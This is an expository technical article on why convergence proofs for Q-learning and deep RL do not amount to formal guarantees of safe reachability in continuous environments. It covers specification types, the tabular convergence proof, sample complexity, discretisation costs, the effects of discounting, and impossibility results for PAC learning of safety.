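# Formal guarantees for deep reinforcement learning in continuous environments: why convergence fails and what can replace it

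## Policies, continuous states and the kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Deep RL uses neural networks. It has produced programs that play video games well, and engineers would like to use it where mistakes can do serious harm, as in driving or running a power grid. A high average score gives little assurance in these settings, because an operator wants to know beforehand that the system will reach its goal without passing through a dangerous state. A formal guarantee is a proof of such a statement from explicit assumptions.

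### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. For a swinging pole, the angle and angular velocity together are enough, but the angle alone is not, because two poles at the same angle may be moving in opposite directions.

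A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It may be deterministic, or draw the action at random from a distribution π(a | s). Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … depends only on chance, so one can ask for the probability that a run has some property. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the policy the controller, write x for the state and u for the action, and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

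The agent aims for a large return, which is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives it two roles. It keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends: rewards of at most 1 add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. It also favours speed, since a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps for 0.84. One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step, a reading that causes trouble once the question is whether the system ever reaches a goal.

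The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Its companion Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s')]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An agent that has the Q of an optimal policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state, without knowing the transition probabilities.

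### Tables, networks and continuous states

If there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can store Q in a table with one cell for each state-action pair. Each update then changes only one cell. The classical proof that learning converges to the optimal Q relies on such a table.

Many tasks do not fit into one. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard exercise, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise after 500 steps. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down on a pad. The state is eight numbers. Six are real: two coordinates,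 two velocities, an angle and an angular velocity. The other two are yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent has four actions (do nothing, or fire one of three engines), but a variant of the task uses continuous throttle settings instead. The agent loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing, on top of smaller rewards at each step.

A state space is continuous when at least one coordinate can take any value in an interval. A computer stores such a coordinate with finite precision, so the number of states is still finite, but a run will hardly ever return to exactly the same one, and the agent would never fill its table. Cutting each coordinate into 100 intervals does not help much. It gives CartPole 100⁴ = 100 million cells and LunarLander 100⁶ × 4, or four trillion. For CartPole, someone must also first choose cut-offs for the two velocities,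 on which Gymnasium sets no limits. The sequence of cells also lacks the Markov property, because where the system sits inside a cell affects which cell it enters next. A result about the grid is therefore not automatically a result about the environment.

Instead of a table, a neural network uses a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes the coordinates of the state as input. For CartPole, a network with one layer of 64 units has 450 weights, from which it computes a Q-value for each action in any state. Using a formula with far fewer parameters than the environment has states is called function approximation. The reason to use a network is that experience in one state also informs the estimates in similar states. But for the same reason, an update in one state also shifts estimates elsewhere, including those that were already right.

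### Goals and dangers as events over whole runs

Rewards specify a goal indirectly. In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, researchers specify the goal directly as a set of runs. Let G be the set of goal states and U the set of unsafe states, with no state in both.

Reachability means that the run enters the goal set at some time:

∃t: s_t ∈ G

Safety means that the run never enters the unsafe set:

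∀t: s_t ∉ U

Safe reachability, or reach-avoid, means that the run enters the goal set and has not entered the unsafe set by then:

∃t: s_t ∈ G and ∀t' ≤ t: s_t' ∉ U

The last line follows Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It places no condition on what happens after arrival, so a lander that touches down on the pad and later tips over has satisfied it. Plain reachability is the special case in which U is empty. The probability of safety is 1 minus the probability of ever entering U. A system can be safe without doing anything useful, for instance by standing still.

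The limits that end a CartPole episode can define the unsafe set, which makes the task one of pure safety. LunarLander is closer to safe reachability. CartPole's 500-step cap also makes it easy to confuse safety over a finite period with safety at all times. A policy that always scores the full 500 points has kept the pole up for 500 steps, but the formula above requires safety for all t.

These are properties of the policy and the environment together. Much of the software for verifying neural networks examines single decisions instead. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where a verifier proves that the network never outputs "forward" for any sensor reading within a given noise range. They call this step-wise verification and consider it the most mature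 class of tools for RL. They also warn that a policy can pass such a test at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound. For example, if each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability of about 0.37.

### Four claims under one name

Papers use the word "guarantee" for at least four claims, which differ in what they quantify over.

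A claim can hold in every run, meaning that from every permitted start and under every possible sequence of disturbances, the run reaches G and avoids U on the way. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places the corresponding hard constraints at the top of a three-level scale of safety. Such a claim generally needs noise with a known bound. If a normally distributed push acts on the position at every step, a push large enough to reach the unsafe set always has a positive probability, and no controller can exclude it.

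A claim can hold with probability at least p:

P_s₀(safe reachability) ≥ p for every permitted start s₀

Here the probability is over the randomness in the run itself. Even p = 1 is slightly weaker than "every run". If a coin is tossed forever, heads will turn up with probability 1, although an endless series of tails is possible. In practice, it matters more whether p applies to the whole run or to a single time step. The middle level of the scale by Brunke and colleagues requires each constraint to hold with probability p at each time step. With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, every run could still violate a constraint at some step, if the violations were spread evenly over the steps. The reach-avoid condition of Žikelić and colleagues applies p to the whole run, with no limit on its length.

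A bound can hold with confidence 1 − δ over the data. Suppose an engineer runs a finished policy 1,000 times from independently drawn starts and it succeeds every time. If its true failure probability were 0.3% or more, the chance of 1,000 straight successes would be below 5%. So the engineer can state, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.3%. The 0.3% limits the chance of failure in a future run, while the 5% covers the chance that the test runs were misleadingly successful. Only more data can reduce the 5%, however carefully the system is operated.

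Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines a learning algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum after a stated number of episodes. For finite MDPs that number grows in proportion to the number of states, so the tabular bound gives no guarantee for a continuous space. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) attributes the δ to the algorithm's sampling and internal randomness. The ε measures lost reward, so a policy within ε of the optimum can still enter the unsafe set if the rewards penalize that too little.

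Lastly, a bound can hold on average over visited states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, prove bounds of this sort on the difference between a real environment and a learned model of it:

E_{s∼ξ}[error(s)] ≤ ε

where ξ is the distribution of states that the policy visits in the long run. An average can be small while individual errors are large. If the error can be at most 1, a state region that the policy visits once in 1,000 steps adds at most 0.001 to the average, however wrong the model is there. This is awkward for safety, since a good policy seldom visits the neighbourhood of the unsafe set, and that is where an error would matter most.

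A single result can combine these claims. Delgrange and colleagues estimate their average from samples, so their result holds on average over visited states and with confidence 1 − δ over the data. Published classifications do not always separate the sources of uncertainty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Its probabilistic class includes both methods that use a probabilistic model and methods that build a model from sampled data, so a number such as "99% safe" from that class may describe the runs, the data or both. Soft constraints only penalise unsafe behaviour in the agent's objective or limit the expected total of such penalties, and do not by themselves amount to any of the four claims.

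### Learning algorithms and finished policies

A convergence theorem shows that a learning algorithm's estimates approach the optimal values as experience grows without limit. Verification proves a property of one finished policy with frozen weights, regardless of how those weights were obtained. Neither result implies the other. A convergence theorem does not guarantee anything about the policy obtained by stopping the algorithm after a million steps, and an engineer may be able to prove a policy safe even if the algorithm that produced it has no theory behind it.

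PAC results fall in between, because they concern the learner but give a finite number of episodes. Steier also describes policy certificates, which use the data so far to bound how far the current policy is from optimal in each episode. He suggests deploying a policy only once this bound is below the tolerance.

Safety during learning is another separate requirement. A robot that explores at random can break itself long before it has a good policy, and Brunke and colleagues want guarantees for the learning period as well as for the final controller. This requirement mostly disappears in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

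### The line example

A small system makes it possible to compare methods by their numbers. A point moves along a line. Its position is x, the action u is a displacement, and w is random noise:

x' = x + u + w, with w uniform on [−0.05, 0.05]

The noise is drawn independently at each step. Training has produced the policy u = −0.5x, which moves the point halfway back to zero. This policy stands in for a neural network and is itself a very small one, with a single weight. The point starts anywhere with |x| ≤ 0.8. The goal set is |x| ≤ 0.15 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1.

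This is an MDP with a continuous state and a continuous action. The safe reachability question is whether, from every start, the point comes within 0.15 of zero before its distance from zero reaches 1. What a method can prove depends on what it may assume. One method may use the formula for x' and the bound on w, while another may have to treat the system as a black box and work from recorded steps.

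### How Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez posed the problem

Delgrange and colleagues consider a policy that a deep RL algorithm has already trained in a black-box environment, a continuous MDP with no explicit model. They grant that RL algorithms have valuable guarantees of convergence in the limit in well-behaved settings, which include finite MDPs and a few continuous ones with function approximation. But they argue that convergence is not sufficient for safety-critical use, and that deep RL lacks even this guarantee because the proofs do not cover general nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. They instead learn a small finite model alongside a simplified copy of the policy, and verify the copy on the model.

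Deep RL loses the convergence proof, but it often trains well in practice, and the lack of a proof does not mean that a given training run will fail. The missing convergence proof is also a separate problem from the missing safety guarantee. Even a tabular agent with a complete convergence proof has no figure for the probability of reaching the goal safely, and a new theorem that restored convergence for neural networks would not provide one.

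## Why tabular Q-learning converges

Q-learning estimates the Q-function of an optimal policy from experience, without a model of the transition probabilities. Christopher Watkins proposed it in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and Watkins and Dayan's *Q-Learning* (1992) gave a detailed proof that it converges. Tsitsiklis's *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994) proved convergence under weaker assumptions. Most of what follows uses Tsitsiklis's proof because it is easier to analyze step by step.

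### The update and the theorem

In state s the agent takes action a, receives the reward r and arrives in state s'. It then changes a single cell of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_a' Q(s', a')]

The expression in square brackets is the target. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards it. Only the r term comes from observation. The rest comes from the table's own highest value for the next state, which may be wrong. Q-learning therefore bootstraps, meaning that it updates an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. The target uses the value of the best-looking next action, whatever the agent actually does. The agent can therefore learn about the optimal policy while following a different rule, such as acting at random, which makes Q-learning an off-policy method.

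Watkins and Dayan proved that, with probability 1, every cell approaches its optimal value Q*(s, a) under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own cell.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes α₁, α₂, … of its successive updates have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum.
- Rewards are bounded.
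- The discount factor γ is below 1.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Tsitsiklis's proof requires only that rewards have finite variance, and it allows the agent to choose what to try next based on what it has seen, which the 1992 proof implicitly ruled out. The result also extends to γ = 1 if every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, one that the system never leaves and where all further rewards are zero. The visiting condition is still required. Watkins and Dayan admitted that it is strong, but argued that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one.

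### The largest error shrinks by the factor γ

Suppose for a moment that the agent knew the transition probabilities. It could then replace every cell with its expected target at once. This operation is the Bellman optimality operator T:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · max_a' Q(s', a')

Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged. Write ‖Q − Q'‖ for the largest difference between two tables over all cells, known as the maximum norm. Then for every cell:

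|(TQ)(s, a) − (TQ')(s, a)| ≤ γ · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · |max_a' Q(s', a') − max_a' Q'(s', a')|

≤ γ · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · ‖Q − Q'‖ = γ · ‖Q − Q'‖

The rewards cancel in the first line. The second line holds because the maxima of two functions differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, and the probabilities add up to 1. When Q' = Q*, each application of T therefore reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. An operator with this property is a contraction.

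A world with two states, A and B, makes this visible. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in B pays 1, everything else pays 0, and γ = 0.5. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the other optimal values follow from that. Starting from a table of zeros, repeated application of T gives:

| Applications of T | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, move) | Q(B, stay) | Q(B, move) | Largest error |
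|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimal values | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The error halves each time. With γ = 0.99, halving it could take 69 applications.

The derivation uses γ < 1 and the maximum norm, but not the finite number of states. It also works for bounded functions on a continuous space, with an integral in place of the sum and some technical conditions. But it can fail in other norms, because T can increase the Euclidean distance between two Q-functions. In the same two-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose Q(B, stay) is already the larger value in B and is raised by 1. After one application of T, two cells are higher by 0.9 each. The largest difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) grows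 from 1 to 1.27. Tsitsiklis gives this as the reason the classical convergence theory, which relies on smooth measures of distance such as the Euclidean one, did not easily cover Q-learning.

A contraction also tolerates some error in how the agent applies it. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, study a version in which the agent approximates T over many small updates before moving on. If the n-th approximation is off by η_n on average in its worst cell, then

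expected new error ≤ γ · old error + η_n

If η_n is a constant η, this bound converges to η/(1 − γ), which is 100η for γ = 0.99. The bound goes to zero only if the approximations become exact in the limit.

### Noisy updates, one cell at a time

A real agent sees one next state and one reward, and updates one cell. Its target equals (TQ)(s, a) plus a noise term w. Whatever has happened before, w averages zero, because the environment draws s' from P(· | s, a) regardless of why the agent chose a. Its behaviour therefore determines how often the agent updates a cell, but not the value the cell moves towards on average, so off-policy learning does no harm in a table.

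The example becomes noisy if staying in B gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is still 1, so the optimal values do not change. If the agent stays in B three times, receives 2, 0 and 2, and uses the step sizes 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, Q(B, stay) goes from 0 to 1, down to 0.83 and up to 1.23. Its error goes from 2 to 1, then 1.17, then 0.77, so a single low reward can undo some of the progress. Q(A, move) is still 0, and its error stays at 1 unless the agent tries that action.

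The infinite sum of step sizes removes the initial value of a cell from the estimate. After n updates, that value still has the weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_n). For the steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, this is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. For 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, whose sum is finite, it only falls to 1/2, so half of an arbitrary starting value would remain in the estimate permanently. The finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. A constant step size violates that condition, and the bound on the squared error in Chen and Maguluri (2026), *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, then has one part that shrinks geometrically and another, proportional to the step size, that never goes away.

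For the noise to average out, its variance must stay bounded, and so the values in the table must stay bounded too. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all cells start between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Each target then lies between 0 and 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ). The new value of a cell is a weighted average of its old value and the target, so it stays in the same range. A neural network does not have this guarantee, because one update shifts many estimates.

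Tsitsiklis then combines the contraction with the fading noise. Suppose that from some time on, no cell has an error above D. By the contraction, each cell's expected target is within γD of the cell's optimal value. Each cell's error is therefore the sum of accumulated noise, which fades, and a remainder whose bound moves towards γD with every update. After enough updates, the error stays below a new bound, γ(1 + 2c)D, where c > 0 is small enough that γ(1 + 2c) is less than 1. In the example with γ = 0.5, c = 0.1 gives 0.6D. Repeating the argument from each new bound shrinks the bounds to zero.

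This last step relies on the table being finite. Each cell's error can fall below the new bound at a different time, and the next round can begin only once every cell's error is below it. With infinitely many cells, that may never happen. The step also requires that every cell be updated infinitely often and that updating one cell leave the others unchanged.

Watkins and Dayan prove convergence differently, by imagining that the agent writes each experience on a card and stacks the cards. This deck defines an artificial game. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top to a card with that state and action, and accepts it with a probability equal to its step size. If the player accepts, they receive the reward on the card and continue from its next state with only the cards below. Otherwise, they keep searching down the deck. The current table holds exactly the optimal values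 of this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones, so its optimal values approach Q*. Watkins and Dayan also assume a table, and mention that Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

In practice the agent meets the visiting condition by acting at random some of the time. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, analyse a rule that makes actions with higher current estimates more likely but gives every action at least a fixed minimum probability. Under this rule, the agent keeps visiting every pair if random behaviour can lead from any state to any other and returns to a state are not limited to multiples of a fixed period longer than one step. They prove that the expected squared error of the worst cell goes to zero and establish how fast.

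### How many samples it takes

The theorem says nothing about speed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a current rate for the simplest setting, in which a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in every round. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Q-learning brings every cell within ε of its optimal value, with high probability, after about

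S · A / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of samples grows in proportion to the size of the table, but much faster with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000 at the same ε. Part of that increase reflects the larger scale of the values, which can now reach 100 instead of 10. If ε is 1% of the largest possible value in both cases, the factor is 100. For γ = 0.99, this accuracy means ε = 1 and about 100 million samples per pair.

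The fourth power comes from the algorithm, not from a loose analysis. Chen and colleagues present an MDP with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning needs that many rounds with standard step sizes. They link the slowness to the maximum in the target, which tends to pick estimates that are too high by chance. If two actions are both worth 0, and their estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is 0.5 on average.

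A learner can do better by counting transitions, building a model from the counts and solving that model. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that this approach finds a policy within ε of the optimum from about S · A · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²) samples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. They also show that no method that fixes its sample counts in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in their theorem is 37², or about 1,400, so these formulas are a better guide to how the number of samples grows than to how many a given task needs.

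An agent that learns from one long run cannot choose its samples. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace S · A with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. They also add a term for the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on which pairs the agent visits. If the least-visited pair comes up once in a million steps, the factor 1/μ_min is a million, even if the table is small.

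### Continuous states and the price of a grid

In a continuous space, a run hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the least-visited state-action pair has a zero share of visits and the bound is infinite. Even a table with a cell for every position on the line would get at most one update per cell, so the noise would never average out. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) accordingly calls the visiting condition infeasible for continuous spaces.

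The obvious repair is discretisation, which divides the continuous states into a grid of cells, but the grid needs too many cells. LunarLander's state consists of eight numbers, two of which are yes-or-no values. Dividing each of the other six into ten intervals gives 10⁶ × 4 = 4 million cells, or 16 million state-action pairs with four actions. At 100 million samples per pair, a simulator running a million steps per second would need about 50 years. Ten intervals per coordinate is still a coarse grid, and halving the cell width in the six real coordinates multiplies the number of cells by 64. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) concluded from the same exponential growth, in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, that such tables are practical only with very few features, the quantities that define the cells.

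A grid also violates an assumption of the proof, because the sequence of cells is not Markov. With cells of width 0.1 on the line and the policy u = −0.5x, a point at x = 0.21 enters the cell between 0.1 and 0.2 with probability 55%, while a point at x = 0.29, in the same starting cell, enters it with probability 95%. The past carries information about where in the cell the point is, so the noise in the target no longer has mean zero given the past.

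Kara and colleagues repair this by treating the cell as an incomplete observation of the true state. They prove that Q-learning on the cells still converges, provided that the exploring policy visits the cells in a sufficiently regular way. It converges to the optimal values of a finite MDP that averages the behaviour of the states within each cell. These are not the values of the original problem. How close they come depends on how smoothly the environment responds to small changes in state and action. Kara and colleagues assume a continuous, bounded reward and distinguish three cases:

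- Under weak continuity, a small change in state and action causes only a small change in the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state. The learned policies then approach the optimum as the grid becomes finer, but there is no bound on the error for a given grid.
- Under continuity in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must shift probability to turn one distribution into another, there is an error bound that depends on the size of the largest cell.
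- Under continuity in total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, the bound depends on the error that the grid is expected to accumulate along a run.

The line example satisfies all three conditions. Moving x by a small distance d, with the action held fixed, shifts the distribution of the next position by d in Wasserstein distance and by 10d in total variation. Without the noise, the next position would be a single point, and any shift in it would raise the total variation distance from 0 to 1, so only the third condition would fail. A discontinuous reward is a problem in all three cases. For example, LunarLander's 100-point crash penalty can separate two nearly identical touchdowns if only one counts as a crash.

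Even a smooth environment may need a very fine grid. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) bounds how steeply the optimal values can change in a task with a fixed number of steps, H. Per unit of distance, let L₁ be the most that the reward can change and L₂ the most that the next-state distribution can change, measured in Wasserstein distance. The optimal values then change by at most L₁(1 + L₂ + … + L₂^(H−1)) per unit of distance. For 50 steps, this bound is about 10 · L₁ if L₂ = 0.9, so that nearby states draw together, and about 1,160 · L₁ if L₂ = 1.1 and they drift apart, as they do for a falling pole. To guarantee the same accuracy from this bound, the system with L₂ = 1.1 needs cells about 117 times narrower than the one with L₂ = 0.9, and therefore more than two trillion times as many cells in six dimensions.

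## Why convergence does not guarantee reaching a goal safely

Even if a finite table meets every condition of the Q-learning convergence theorem, the theorem only describes what happens as training continues forever. It also concerns expected discounted reward, not the probability of reaching the goal safely.

### Limits and finite training runs

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define convergence in the limit to mean that, with probability 1, the values of the policies a learner outputs approach the optimal value. A learner that meets this definition would still meet it if its first billion policies were replaced with random ones. Alur and colleagues add that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, depending on the unknown transition probabilities.

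For tabular methods with discounted reward, finite-sample bounds fill this gap. If every table entry is within e of its optimal value, picking the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2e per step, and the discounted losses over a whole run add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, that is 0.2. More samples make e smaller. But even an agent with the exact optimal values may choose a policy that is less likely to reach the goal than another available policy.

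### How discounting changes the goal

Let the agent receive a reward of 1 on reaching the goal set and nothing otherwise, and let the run end at the goal or in the unsafe set. If τ is the step at which the agent arrives, the value of a policy is

V = E[γ^τ]

where a run that never arrives has τ = ∞ and counts as 0. The probability of safe reachability is P(τ < ∞). The two can rank policies differently:

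| Policy | Probability of arrival | V at γ = 0.99 | V at γ = 0.999 | V at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 10 half the time, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Always arrives at step 100 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Always arrives at step 200 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.819 | 0.980 |
| Always arrives at step 2,000 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.819 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent ranks the policy that fails half the time above all three that always succeed. V is never larger than the probability of arrival, so an exact value of 0.452 implies a probability of at least 0.452, but this bound can be very loose. A value of 0.134 could come from a policy that always arrives at step 200 or from one that usually fails.

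If the interaction has probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, V is the probability of reaching the goal before it stops. At γ = 0.99, the interaction lasts 100 steps on average. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) builds this reading into its specification language, where an operator such as "eventually" has a constant probability of expiring at each step. This lets a learner approximate the task in finite time.

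Discounting also shrinks penalties for danger. At γ = 0.99, a certain crash at step 500 reduces the expected return by 0.0066 times the penalty, while a 1% risk of a crash at the first step reduces it by 0.0099 times the penalty. The agent therefore prefers the certain crash, however large the penalty is.

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward encodes reachability correctly for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the entire history of the run. In their example, a direct action leads to the goal at once, and another action leads to a waiting state. If the agent can never leave the waiting state, a correct reward must favour the direct action by some margin. Now suppose that the direct action fails with a tiny probability, and that the waiting state leads to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. The discounted returns hardly change, so the same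 reward still favours the direct action, even though waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the direct action can fail.

For instance, suppose the direct action succeeds with probability 0.99 and the waiting state leads to the goal with probability 0.001 per step. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the direct action has a value of 0.98 and waiting has a value of 0.09.

### Letting γ approach 1

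As γ approaches 1, γ^τ approaches 1 for every run that reaches the goal, so V approaches the probability of reaching it. In a finite MDP there is a threshold for γ above which every policy optimal for V also maximises that probability. In the example with the waiting state, the threshold is about 0.99999. If the waiting state led to the goal a thousand times less often, 1 − γ would have to be about a thousand times smaller. Alur and colleagues find the same weakness in published methods that turn more complex goals into rewards. These methods are correct for parameters close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know, so in practice users pick a large default.

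A larger γ also makes learning slower. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 could increase the number of Bellman operator applications needed to halve the largest error from 69 to about 69,000. The same change multiplies the number of samples in Zurek and Chen's bound by a billion. That bound covers the worst case when rewards can come at every step, so a task with a single reward for reaching the goal may need fewer samples.

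At γ = 1, the contraction property no longer holds, and the Bellman equation may have many solutions. For example, suppose an agent can either wait or take a gamble that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise fails permanently. The value of this state must satisfy V = max(V, 0.5), which is true for every number from 0.5 to 1, so an estimate that starts at 1 can stay there forever. The γ = 1 version of the Q-learning theorem excludes this case by requiring every policy to eventually reach an absorbing state.

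An average-reward objective avoids discounting. Alur and colleagues use one bit of memory that switches from 0 to 1 when the run reaches the goal, and give a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average reward is 1 if the run ever reaches the goal, however long that takes, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of reaching the goal. For safe reachability, the bit must stay at 0 if the run enters the unsafe set before reaching the goal.

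Without memory, average rewards can misrepresent even a simple task. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) compares two routes for sending a packet. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet before passing it on, so this route is never safe. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives safely. If the designer attaches costs only to the final states "received" and "stolen", the agent chooses the second route only if receiving the packet costs more than having it stolen.

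Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for properties of whole runs, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In LTL, safe reachability is "not unsafe until goal". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that any LTL goal on a finite MDP translates into an average reward if the reward may depend on a finite memory. Its example of why memory matters is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit does not affect a long-run average, so a memoryless reward gives the same score to a car that never stops there. The paper also gives the first proof that an algorithm can learn LTL goals in the limit. The algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching 1, but the proof does not give a number of samples after which the policy is good enough.

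### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Suppose an action is harmless except for a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. In 10,000 trials, the agent sees a crash with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. But if its policy repeats the action forever, a crash occurs with probability 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a crash penalty of 1, this eventual crash lowers the discounted value by only about 0.0001. Discounted reward can be learned from a bounded number of samples because small errors in the estimated probabilities have small effects on it. But the probability of staying safe forever can drop from 1 to 0 when a transition probability changes by one in a million.

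Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety. In their example, the agent can stay in its starting state or move to a second state and remain there. In environment A, staying at the start is always safe, but the second state leads to the unsafe state with a small probability d at each step. In environment B, staying at the start has that risk and the second state is always safe. No policy is close to optimal in both environments.

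Suppose an algorithm outputs a policy after every step and, with 90% confidence, at most N of these policies are bad, where N does not depend on the transition probabilities. We can choose d small enough that the first 2N + 1 transitions probably contain no accident. With N = 10,000 and d = 10⁻⁶, the chance of this is 98%. The algorithm then sees the same data in both environments. To keep its guarantee, at least N + 1 of its first 2N + 1 policies would have to be good for A with a probability of at least 80%, and the same would have to hold for B. Since these probabilities add up to more than 100%, both would sometimes happen at once, and at least one policy would then be good for both environments, which is impossible. Alur and colleagues note that a modified version of the proof covers reachability. The result for safety also rules out a PAC algorithm for average reward, since an average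 reward can encode safety.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not. The result holds even if the learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Reachability, safety at all times and safe reachability are therefore not PAC-learnable without further assumptions.

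Their proof also uses a pair of environments. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, nothing happens. In the other environment, the actions have swapped roles. Until the learner sees a transition to the goal or the dead end, it can only guess which action is right. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

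samples. For δ = 0.05, this is 2.3 million if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the bound to every other non-finitary formula by finding a pattern of behaviour that, if repeated forever, either satisfies or violates the formula, although at any moment a different continuation would reverse that result. They assign this pattern to the state in which the agent waits, which makes satisfying the formula as hard as reaching the goal.

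They also tested several published algorithms for LTL goals on the two-action environment, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. With Q-learning using a reward encoding of the goal, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 for every p as samples accumulated, but smaller values of p required more samples to reach a 90% success rate. A user who does not know p cannot tell how far the success rate has risen during training.

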